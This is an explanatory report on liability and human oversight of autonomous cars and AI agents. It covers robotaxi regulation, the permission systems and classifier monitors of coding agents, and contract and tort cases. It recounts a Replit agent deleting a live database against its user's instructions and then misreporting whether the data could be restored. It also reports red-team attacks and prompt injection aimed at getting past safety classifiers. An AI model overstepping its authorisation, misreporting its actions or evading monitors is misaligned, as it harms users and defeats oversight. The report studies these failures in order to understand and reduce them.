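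Federal prosecutors then charged Cruise with giving NHTSA a false record to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Under the November 2024 deal described in the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise accepted responsibility, paid $500,000 and agreed to three years of conditions. If Cruise breaks the conditions in that period, prosecutors can revive the charge. The deal is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's conclusion ten months earlier that the evidence so far didn't establish an intent to mislead regulators.

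Prosecutors charged Cruise but don't appear to have charged any individual employee. The employees identified as responsible for the conduct had left by the time of the deal. In Tempe, the safety driver was convicted and prosecutors cleared Uber. Cruise had no one in the car to prosecute, and its criminal penalty was for misreporting the crash, not for how the car drove.

### Who is the driver under California law?

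Section 38750 of California's Vehicle Code defines the "operator" of an autonomous vehicle as the person in the driver's seat or, if nobody is there, the person who causes the technology to engage. The code counts a corporation as a person. The operator of a driverless taxi is therefore most naturally read as the company that sends it out, rather than the passenger or a remote agent who answers one question.

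For years, a police officer who saw a robotaxi break a traffic law couldn't write an ordinary ticket for a moving violation, because that needs a human driver. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn but couldn't write a ticket.

Since July 2026, under a 2024 state law, AB 1777, an officer can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which in this law means the company that holds the permit. The notice goes to the DMV, which can investigate and act against the permit, but it isn't a fine. The law makes the company answer for the car's driving, much as Britain plans to do with its authorised entities. It also requires a phone line on which first responders can reach a human within 30 seconds. During the blackout, Waymo took far longer than that to answer.

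The DMV can learn from a notice about a pattern that a single fine might hide. But a human driver who gets a ticket faces a definite penalty that day, whereas a notice leads to a penalty only if the DMV acts on it.

### The freeway ban of November 2026

On 11 November 2026, the DMV used its power over permits to bar Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that three Waymos had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 and another had tried to pass highway patrol cars holding back traffic on Highway 280. The DMV found an "imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective measures.

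Waymo said the incidents near the construction site had caused no collisions or injuries. It also paused freeway rides in other states, its second halt to freeway service in 2026, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The California restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), but the company's cars can still use city streets.

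The DMV could act without identifying a careless employee or waiting for someone to get hurt, and it could restrict every car that ran the same software. Punishing one driver wouldn't have restricted the other cars or made them better at recognising a construction zone.

### 82% fewer injury crashes

Waymo defends its cars mainly by citing their crash record. It analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026).

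Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, compared the crash rate per mile of Waymo's cars over their first 56.7 million driverless miles with that of human drivers. They estimated the human rate from police crash records and traffic data for the same cities, then adjusted it for the areas where Waymo's cars drove most. They also raised it to allow for crashes that people never report to the police, because Waymo has to report even minor ones.

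Critics can fairly object that Waymo's own staff chose the benchmark. The adjustment for unreported crashes is an estimate, and a larger adjustment makes Waymo look better. NHTSA has estimated that about 32% of injury crashes go unreported. If the 82% figure uses that estimate, removing the adjustment would lower it to about 74%, which is still a large difference.

The comparison also depends on which human drivers are chosen, since an average that includes drunk drivers and old cars is easier to beat than a sober driver in a new car with automatic braking. The figure is also weak evidence about deaths. Americans die on the roads at a rate of roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, 270 million miles would produce about three deaths, so one or two fatal crashes could greatly change the comparison.

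These objections make the exact percentage uncertain, but they probably don't explain the whole gap. The record is also the combined result of the cars and their remote staff. Since Waymo doesn't disclose how often agents help, nobody outside the company can work out how the cars would do without them.

A crash rate doesn't show who was responsible for a particular crash. Waymo counts crashes its cars were involved in, including those where another driver hit a stationary Waymo and those its software caused. A pedestrian with a claim against the company has to show what went wrong in one collision, and the crashes Waymo avoided elsewhere are irrelevant to that. The rate also leaves out failures that hurt nobody, such as when a car illegally passed the school bus, or when one drove into the construction closure, which led to the freeway ban.

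## Coding agents and the approval prompt

A robotaxi contacts remote staff only when its software meets an ambiguous situation. Coding agents, which write and run software on a user's computer, instead began by asking the user to approve almost everything they did. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is the best-documented example because the company has published figures on how people answered. During 2026, Anthropic gave most of this approval work to a second AI model, so the user went from being a required human to a backup.

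### From a prompt for every command to a second model

Claude Code originally asked for approval by default before every file write and every command, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains. If the user didn't answer this permission prompt, the action didn't run, so the design required a human. As a result, users couldn't start a large task and walk away. They could turn the prompts off, but that removed the check altogether.

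In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode as a compromise between those two settings, at first as a research preview on its Team plan. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent does low-risk work, such as reading files, without review. Before a riskier action runs, a second model, the classifier, compares it with what the user asked for. The classifier blocks actions that look destructive, would send private data elsewhere or go beyond what the user authorised. The agent then receives the reason for the refusal and either looks for a safer method or asks the user.

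From 14 August, new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user had set a different default, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In October the company announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. By early December, newer versions of Claude Code started in auto mode on every plan, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Auto mode still never approves some actions by itself, such as deleting critical folders.

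After three refusals in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code switches back to manual approvals, and the user becomes a required human again. If the agent is running unattended and can't ask anyone, the process ends.

Harmless work should rarely trigger a return to the user. When Anthropic ran the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its own employees' sessions, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. At that rate, it would take about 5,000 harmless actions to produce twenty mistaken blocks. A return to the user therefore usually means that the agent keeps proposing something the classifier blocks, rightly or wrongly.

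But the counter only counts refusals, so the user gets no warning when the classifier lets a dangerous action through. A Level 3 car has the same limitation, since it can only request help with problems it has detected.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts in the figures Anthropic published in March, and 97% in those it published in August. Anthropic attributes these rates to approval fatigue.

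The percentage alone doesn't prove this. If only one command in a hundred were bad, a perfectly careful user would approve 99% of them, and Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Its comparison with plans is more informative. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for a whole piece of work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so they evidently do object to some of what they are asked to approve. But a plan gives them more to disagree about, so part of the gap may have nothing to do with attention.

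Many users had already stopped answering approval prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off, and 62% of users had at some point either used that setting or told Claude Code not to ask again about a command. The default design still required a human, but these users had made themselves backup humans, with no classifier to take their place.

### The test with 1,053 people

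To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not on what. They worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

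The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

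People also got worse during a session, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This fall of about 70% is much steeper than the decline of about 15% over half an hour found in vigilance research. Some of it may be due to differences between testers, because those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start.

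Even at the start, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so fatigue can't be the whole problem. Showing people fewer prompts would probably help, but not enough to make them reliable if the prompts stayed the same.

### Would using both checks help?

A coding agent could keep both the classifier and the person. The testers missed 86.4% of the dangerous commands and the classifier missed 11.0%. If their errors were independent, about 9.5% of the dangerous commands (0.864 × 0.110) would get past both.

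The study's counts suggest that people's errors and the classifier's weren't independent. 110 commands (10.4%) got past both checks. People caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, a difference that chance would rarely produce. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to recognise too.

Adding a person to the classifier would therefore have reduced the misses only from 11.0% to 10.4%, or by six commands in 1,053. The user would have had to go back to answering every prompt, which adds a lot of delay. These testers caught a slightly smaller share of errors than the 15% assumed for the inattentive approver in the earlier example with 1,000 payments.

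### A company testing its own product

Anthropic ran this study on its own product and published the results in the announcement that made auto mode the default. It also gains from fewer interruptions. Agents that run longer generally use more of the service it sells, and it tells customers that auto mode users on its business plans produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code).

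The test environment was artificial in ways that could have biased the result in either direction. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, and a developer whose company's database is at stake might read more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful. The commands were also clearly dangerous and may have looked unrelated to the task, which would make them easier to catch for a classifier that compares each action with the user's request.

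An agent's real mistakes are less obvious. In March Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. It missed 17%, or about nine, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the user as having agreed to it. Some of the 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action, so attentive people were catching at least some real mistakes.

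Anthropic wrote at the time that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. Its August claim that the mode is at least as safe as manual review is compatible with this, because that claim is about an average user clicking through prompts. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode. Anthropic's documentation recommends manual approval for sensitive work, so the manual sessions may have been riskier to begin with. Another limitation is that a model graded the harm.

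Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, built attacks to defeat the classifier, and the share that got through fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Another outside company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which text on a web page or in a file contains instructions meant to hijack the agent. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded when the same models ran without permission checks, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves.

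These limits cannot fully account for the gap of 75 percentage points between the classifier and the testers. The experiment is good evidence that routine permission prompts are a poor safeguard, but weaker evidence that the classifier would stop 89% of the dangerous actions an agent might take in real work.

### What experienced users do instead

Users were giving up step-by-step approval before auto mode existed. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which Anthropic published in February 2026, analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and Anthropic's models. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

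More experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between when Claude Code starts and when it next stops. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. This changes their role from required human to backup.

That explanation is plausible, but an interruption doesn't always mean that someone caught a dangerous action. The most common reason, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and people who reach 750 sessions may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

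Someone who only interrupts must also be watching at the right time. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Few people will watch a screen for that long. Claude Code partly makes up for this by stopping to ask questions. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it.

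Anthropic uses the findings to argue against laws that would require a person to approve every action, because such rules would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but its experiment with the testers supports it for routine commands. Approval may still be useful for irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer, because an interruption would come too late. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, so a user could approve each one without frequent prompts.

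Software is also unusually easy to check after an agent writes it, because a developer can run and test it. A lawyer checking an agent's research may have to repeat much of it. The way programmers oversee agents may therefore be a poor guide to how other professions will.

### OpenAI's and Google's rules

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, depends more on a sandbox, a technical barrier that limits which files and networks the agent can reach. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex normally edits files and runs commands inside the user's project without asking, but it needs approval to change files elsewhere or use the network. The user is therefore a backup human for work inside the sandbox and a required human for anything outside it.

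OpenAI has its own version of the second reviewer, called Auto-review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its effect with 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no review. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user without Auto-review, but the reviewing agent approved 713 and refused seven. After those refusals, Codex found a safer method in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

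In OpenAI's tests, Auto-review refused 90.3% of simulated actions in which an agent overstepped its task. OpenAI doesn't present the system as a guarantee, and its testers were able to mislead it in some cases. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a limit like Claude Code's, under which Codex stops its current turn after three refusals in a row or ten within the last 50 reviews. If the reviewer doesn't answer in time, the action doesn't run.

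The two companies differ most in their defaults. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese version of its permissions guide, recommends starting with manual approval for most tasks, and users of the desktop app have to enable Auto-review in the settings. OpenAI is also stricter about actions that affect other people. When ChatGPT gained access to Apple's Messages app in August 2026, the user had to approve each message before ChatGPT sent it, according to iClarified's *ChatGPT for Mac Adds Apple Messages Plugin* (2026).

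*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Google's rules varied by product. Its Gemini chat assistant carried out one set of actions and then waited for the user's next message. But an agent that a company had built and deployed with Gemini Enterprise could start when an email arrived or a database changed, and finish without anyone's involvement.

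| Agent and setting | What needs the user's answer | If the user does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, manual | Most file edits, commands and network use | It waits |
| Claude Code, auto | Little, until three refusals in a row or 20 in a session | It carries on, but waits once the prompts return |
| Codex, manual approval | Anything beyond the project or on the network | It works inside the sandbox and waits at the edge |
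| Codex, Auto-review | Little, until three refusals in a row or ten in 50 reviews | It carries on, but stops at the limit |
| Gemini chat, end of 2025 | The next step after each set of actions | It waits |
| Deployed Gemini Enterprise agent, end of 2025 | Possibly nothing during a task | It carries on |

Other companies differed even more. Staufer and colleagues found that ChatGPT Agent needed approval for sensitive steps such as paying at a checkout, while Perplexity's Comet, an agent built into a web browser, continued by itself once given a task. Twenty of the 30 agents had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four ran autonomously with no documented stop control, so their users may have little ability to act as a backup.

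### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business software community SaaStr, was testing a coding agent from Replit. He expected to approve changes before the agent made them. According to SFist (2025), the agent had instructions to "always show all proposed changes before implementing." Lemkin had also declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the live system.

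The agent deleted the live database anyway. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. When Lemkin asked about restoring it, the agent replied that a rollback wouldn't work. He tried one regardless and recovered the data himself.

Lemkin was a required human only under his own instructions, which told the agent to get his approval. The software still let it run the deletion command without that approval. A working permission prompt would have held the deletion until he answered, but he would still have had to notice what he was approving, which most of Anthropic's testers failed to do.

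The agent also produced an explanation that it had "panicked". This is poor evidence of the cause, because a language model can generate a plausible but false account of its behaviour. The agent's wrong answer about the rollback is a good reason not to rely on its explanation. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such an answer.

Lemkin restored the lost data himself. NDTV reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and promised Lemkin a refund for the trouble and an investigation. News reports don't give the refund amount or mention a lawsuit, so the case did not establish who is liable for an agent's acts.

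Replit's main technical response was to automatically separate the development database from the live one. It also improved its rollback system and began work on a mode in which the agent can only plan and chat. The separation is probably the most valuable of these changes because it limits what the agent can destroy even if the agent ignores an instruction and the user approves the wrong command.

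### Autonomy scales for agents

For decades, researchers have ranked machines by how much they involve people. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's agents by risk, traces the practice to a ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely. For agents, it adopts the five user roles that Feng and colleagues proposed, from operator to observer, and calls for stricter governance in the roles closer to observer.

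The scales use the same words for different things. At level 3 of Feng and colleagues' scale, the *user* is a consultant, whom the agent asks for expertise and preferences. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes another scale, by Morris and colleagues, in which the *AI* is a consultant at level 2 and acts only when a person calls on it. A company that says its product works "at the consultant level" could therefore mean either of two nearly opposite arrangements.

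Claude Code is hard to place on Feng and colleagues' scale. In manual mode, the agent plans its own work, as a fairly autonomous agent would, but it needs permission for most steps, which Feng and colleagues treat as a sign of low autonomy. Auto mode is closest to level 4, where the user is an approver. But the scale measures the user's involvement, and in auto mode a classifier model gives most of the approvals. An agent with a good classifier and an agent with no check could therefore be at the same level, although the first is much safer.

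*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) offers a scale closer to the driving levels. Its level 3 agent works alone in some conditions and decides when to hand control back to a person. This fits auto mode quite well, since Claude Code works alone until the refusals accumulate. The handover is much less dangerous than in a car, because a coding agent can usually wait for hours without harm. But its user may return to a long list of changes with little idea of how the agent arrived at them.

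Feng and colleagues had already identified "meaningless rubber stamping" as an open problem at level 4. They also noted that an agent that needs only a simple approval to do something risky may be about as dangerous as one that needs none. Anthropic's experiment supports them. Its testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands, so the step from approver to observer, which looks large on the scale, would have removed little protection.

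A single product can also cover several levels. Staufer and colleagues placed ChatGPT Agent at levels 2 to 4. They placed HubSpot's business agents at levels 1 to 3 while a customer designed them, but at level 5 once they ran automatically. Levels are therefore more useful for describing a particular setting or action than a whole product.

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate, and that the developer renew the certificate when the agent's tools or surroundings change. But Claude Code's users can switch permission modes mid-session, so a single certificate would have to cover the most permissive mode and would give little information about the others. A separate certificate for each mode would be more informative, especially if it also specified which mode new users get by default.

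## Contracts and damage when a company's agent acts alone

Jason Lemkin's dispute with Replit did not settle who is responsible when an agent acts without the approval its user demanded. Because software is not a legal person, courts treat an agent's act as the act of some person or company, which is called attribution. The rules for contracts are fairly settled and don't require anyone to have looked at the deal, but the rules for damage are much less settled.

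### Contracts that nobody reviewed

The main American text is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute that every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 14, two "electronic agents" can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. A person and an electronic agent can also form one, as when someone buys a book from a website. Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14* contains the same rule in state law.

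A contract needs intention. A program has none, but according to the act's official comments, the intention comes from programming and using the machine. The comments call an electronic agent a tool and say that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. In 1999 the drafters also considered that software might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and they left courts free to interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly.

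Section 14 makes the user of a purchasing agent a backup human at most. If the user does nothing, the agent can complete the deal and the user has to honour it. Ordinary contract law still determines whether an exchange between two programs forms a contract, and on what terms.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It has no force until a country enacts it. Under the model law, a contract isn't invalid solely because no human reviewed it (UNCITRAL, 2025). The law attributes an automated system's action to whomever the parties' agreed procedure identifies, or otherwise to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". The attribution applies even if the outcome was unexpected.

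Earlier UNCITRAL texts were written for businesses that ran their own software, while the model law allows for a business that uses somebody else's system and has little control over its programming. To identify the user, a court could consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action. A shop that uses a software agent to buy stock would therefore normally be the buyer, even if an AI company runs the model.

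### An order for 1,000 units instead of 100

Suppose a shop tells its agent to buy 100 units at $10 each, and the agent orders 1,000 from a supplier's automated system, which accepts at once. The shop expected to pay $1,000 and now has a contract for $10,000. The supplier received a clear order and couldn't see the shop's instruction, so the contract binds the shop unless some rule releases it.

The American act has rules for errors, in section 10, but they depend on who made the mistake and how.

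| What happened | Can the buyer cancel? |
|---|---|
| A person typed 1,000 on the supplier's website, which gave no chance to prevent or correct the error | Yes, if they report it promptly, return the goods as instructed and haven't benefited from them |
| A person typed 1,000, then confirmed it on a screen that displayed the order | Only under the general law of mistake or the contract itself |
| The shop's agent ordered 1,000, and the supplier skipped an agreed check that would have caught the error | Yes, if the shop did its own part of the check |
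| The shop's agent ordered 1,000, and the parties had agreed no check | Only under the general law of mistake or the contract itself |

A seller can't use a contract to remove the right in the first row, but the right covers only errors that an individual makes when dealing with another person's electronic agent. A shopper who sends their own agent to the same website loses this protection, even if the agent makes the same mistake the shopper might have made.

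The general law of mistake offers less protection. In the United States, a party who alone was mistaken can usually cancel only if it didn't bear the risk of the mistake. It must also show that the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or that enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. An order for 1,000 units should make the supplier suspicious if the shop has ordered about 100 a month for three years, but not if the shop is a new customer. A court might also find that the shop accepted the risk by letting its agent order any quantity.

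An optional article in UNCITRAL's model law stops the supplier from relying on the order if the shop couldn't reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the shop didn't expect it. The first condition may be hard to meet, because companies that sell agents warn customers that agents make mistakes. Under the law's guide, information about the system is relevant to what a user should have expected, but not necessarily decisive.

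Even if the shop can't cancel, it may not have to pay the full price of the unwanted stock. If it refuses 900 units with a contract price of $9,000 and the supplier resells them at $8 each, the supplier's basic loss is $1,800.

### Whether an approval click changes the answer

Suppose the agent asks the shop's manager to approve an order for 1,000 units, and the manager clicks "yes" without reading it. The contract would bind the shop even without the click. The click mainly weakens the shop's argument that the order was a mistake, because the supplier can argue that a person saw the quantity and accepted it. Most of Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands, but contract law generally holds people to what they agree to, even if they didn't read it.

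The manager can't use the protection for individuals either, because the mistake happened while the manager was dealing with the shop's own agent. If the prompt had shown 100 units and the agent had then ordered 1,000, the manager's click would be good evidence that the shop wanted only 100, and could support a claim against the agent's developer. But the supplier never saw the prompt, so it could still enforce the order unless it had some other reason to suspect a mistake.

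Requiring the manager's approval protects the shop most reliably when the manager doesn't answer, because the order is never sent. A $1,500 spending limit enforced by the software would be better, because it would block this order even if the manager approved it without thinking.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

An agent can also cause a loss by giving wrong information. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the date on their ticket. But it also linked to a page where the airline said it didn't accept such requests after travel.

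Moffatt paid full fare for a return trip from Vancouver to Toronto, and applied for a partial refund six days after the first booking. Air Canada refused, although one of its representatives admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words". Moffatt had also phoned the airline on the day of the first booking and learned that the reduced fare was about C$380 each way, but there was no evidence that anyone mentioned the rule about applying later.

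In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It didn't explain why. The tribunal took the argument to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

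Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation. This claim requires a duty of care, a false or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. Air Canada's best argument was that the correct rule was one click away. The tribunal replied that customers had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another and shouldn't have to check them against each other. The airline also cited the terms of its tariff but didn't produce them.

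The award was C$650.88 in damages, plus C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees, or C$812.02 in total. (Two slips in the tribunal's addition seem to have cost Moffatt C$20. Its own figures for the fares, charges and taxes give damages of C$670.88.)

*Moffatt* is a sensible decision but a weak precedent, because small-claims decisions don't bind higher courts, Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. The tribunal also found Air Canada careless without any evidence of how it had built or tested the chatbot. A company that could prove thorough testing might win a similar case. If the chatbot had sold Moffatt a ticket at the lower fare, the dispute would have been about a contract, and careful testing would not have been a defence.

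### California's ban on blaming the AI

California has since barred the argument that the tribunal attributed to Air Canada. Under Civil Code section 1714.46, defendants in civil cases who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Assembly Bill 316, which created the section, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

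The bill only removes the defence that the agent acted alone. The California Legislature clarified in amendments in September 2025 that defendants keep their other defences and can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability. If a contractor's coding agent deletes a customer's database, for example, the contractor can't defend itself by saying that the agent did it alone, but it can argue that it took reasonable care or that the customer was partly at fault for keeping no copy. The customer still has to prove a claim such as negligence.

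"Nobody could have predicted that the model would do this" is a permitted argument about foreseeability, but it is also close to the banned defence that the AI acted autonomously. Courts may find it hard to separate the two. They could ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, rather than the exact way it happened, as they often do in negligence cases. If an agent has permission to delete files, it is foreseeable that it may delete the wrong ones, even if nobody could have predicted why.

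### Mobley v. Workday

Hiring software raises the question of whether its supplier can be liable along with the employer that uses it. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through a screening platform run by Workday. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) recounts that every employer rejected him, often within minutes and frequently before anyone on staff had opened his file. In February 2023 Mobley sued Workday instead of the employers.

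The federal laws the plaintiff relies on mainly bind employers, but they define "employer" to include an employer's agent. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. The court accepted that Workday could be an agent, since its customers had plausibly delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. In this argument, "agent" refers to Workday, a company that can pay damages, rather than to its software.

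The case against the supplier, Workday, is stronger when the employer's staff do less of the screening. An employer delegates relatively little if its recruiters read every application and treat Workday's result as one factor. It delegates more if the software rejects people before anyone opens their files, because the software is then doing part of the recruiter's job. Requiring a human to approve each rejection would therefore weaken the case, at least if that person really reviewed the applications.

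By late 2026 the case had survived several attempts to end it:

- In May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for a nationwide collective action on age discrimination, according to Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools*. This allows other applicants to join.
- In January 2026 Workday argued that the federal age law doesn't protect job applicants from "disparate impact", meaning a practice that disadvantages a group whether or not anyone intended it. HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts had taken that view, but the judge refused to dismiss the claims.
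- Mobley filed a third amended complaint in March.
- A June ruling let disability claims proceed on the allegation that the software may use indirect signs of disability, such as gaps in employment, according to the law firm FMG Law.

The court also rejected Workday's argument that it couldn't be liable under California law if its customer wasn't. Lawyers at Duane Morris explain that an employer's agent can be directly liable in California for its own discrimination. These rulings allow Mobley to try to prove that the software discriminated, but they don't establish that it did. A disparate impact claim is well suited to software because he doesn't have to prove what anyone intended.

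### What the terms of agent products can and can't do

Companies that sell agents try to settle some of these questions by contract. In its December 2024 terms of use, OpenAI told users to evaluate output, with human review where appropriate, before using or sharing it. Anthropic addressed agents more directly in its 2025 consumer terms, telling users to independently confirm the accuracy of both outputs and actions. Both companies also capped what a user could recover at $100 or the fees paid over a set period, whichever was greater. The period was the previous 12 months for OpenAI and the previous six for Anthropic.

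These terms make the user a required human by rule, even when the product keeps running without the user. Under them, the user also bears most of a large loss. If an agent destroys $50,000 worth of data belonging to a user who pays $20 a month, that user could recover at most $240 under the first cap and $120 under the second, unless a court refused to enforce the cap.

A contract generally binds only the people who agreed to it. A stranger whose server the agent wipes never accepted the cap or promised to review anything, so they can sue the user, the developer or both. Likewise, the bystanders in the Benavides case hadn't agreed to Tesla's manual, and the jury found Tesla partly liable.

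The terms can still affect a stranger's claim indirectly. A developer can cite them as proof that it warned users, and a court can treat a user's failure to review an action as carelessness. A business customer may also have promised to reimburse the developer for such claims. In that case, if the stranger wins against the developer, the customer pays.

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have published a judgment on who pays when an AI agent buys something or destroys property without its user's required approval. *Moffatt* concerned wrong advice and *Mobley* concerns the screening of applicants, so neither case directly covers this situation.

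### Negligence, product liability or strict liability

Most proposals for filling this gap build on negligence, product liability or strict liability.

A negligence rule is fair to careful companies and needs little new law. But a victim gets nothing if everyone was careful. Even if someone was careless, the victim may struggle to show what a careful developer would have done, especially if the developer holds all the evidence. In September 2026 US senators were debating a duty of care that wouldn't depend on victims bringing lawsuits. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the commerce secretary could request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

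Under product liability, it is hard to show a defect in an agent that works well 99,999 times and fails once. A missing safeguard, such as a spending limit, is probably easier to prove than a flaw inside the model. The EU's new product liability directive wouldn't compensate a shop for 900 unwanted units or a company for lost business data, because it covers only injury and certain damage to consumers' property and data.

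The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (October 2026), Jahangir interviewed the Italian MEP Brando Benifei about the gaps this left and the case for a new European approach. The debate now includes harm that agents cause during testing, before a company has put anything on sale.

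Strict liability could lead developers to take more precautions than negligence would. Suppose an agent causes $5,000 of harm once in every 100,000 tasks, or 5 cents per task on average. An extra safety check that costs 2 cents per task would halve the average harm to 2.5 cents.

| Rule | Does the developer add the check? | Developer's cost per task | Victims' uncompensated loss per task |
|---|---|---|---|
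| Strict liability | Yes, because 2 + 2.5 is less than 5 | 4.5 cents | 0 |
| Negligence, if a court would expect the check | Yes | 2 cents | 2.5 cents |
| Negligence, if a court wouldn't know to expect it | Probably not | 0 | 5 cents |

The last row gives the best argument for strict liability. Developers know far more than judges about which safeguards are possible, and strict liability gives developers a reason to use that knowledge. It also raises the price of risky agents to reflect the harm they cause.

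However, the table assumes that the developer can pay. A company with $5 billion can't compensate for $50 billion of damage, so liability doesn't deter it enough from taking the worst risks. Insurance requirements would help, but probably not for the largest disasters. Developers can also fairly object that they don't control how customers use an agent. A customer may switch off the safeguards, or give the agent access to a live database when it needs only a copy.

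A law could deal with that objection by reducing the developer's share when the user was careless. It shouldn't let the developer escape liability entirely because the user clicked "approve". Otherwise developers would have a reason to add prompts that nobody reads, and the user would become what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

### The SAFE AI Act and the CLAIM Act

Two proposals in Congress would increase developers' liability. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the first in October 2026. Her CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). This matters because a product's terms can't bind third parties.

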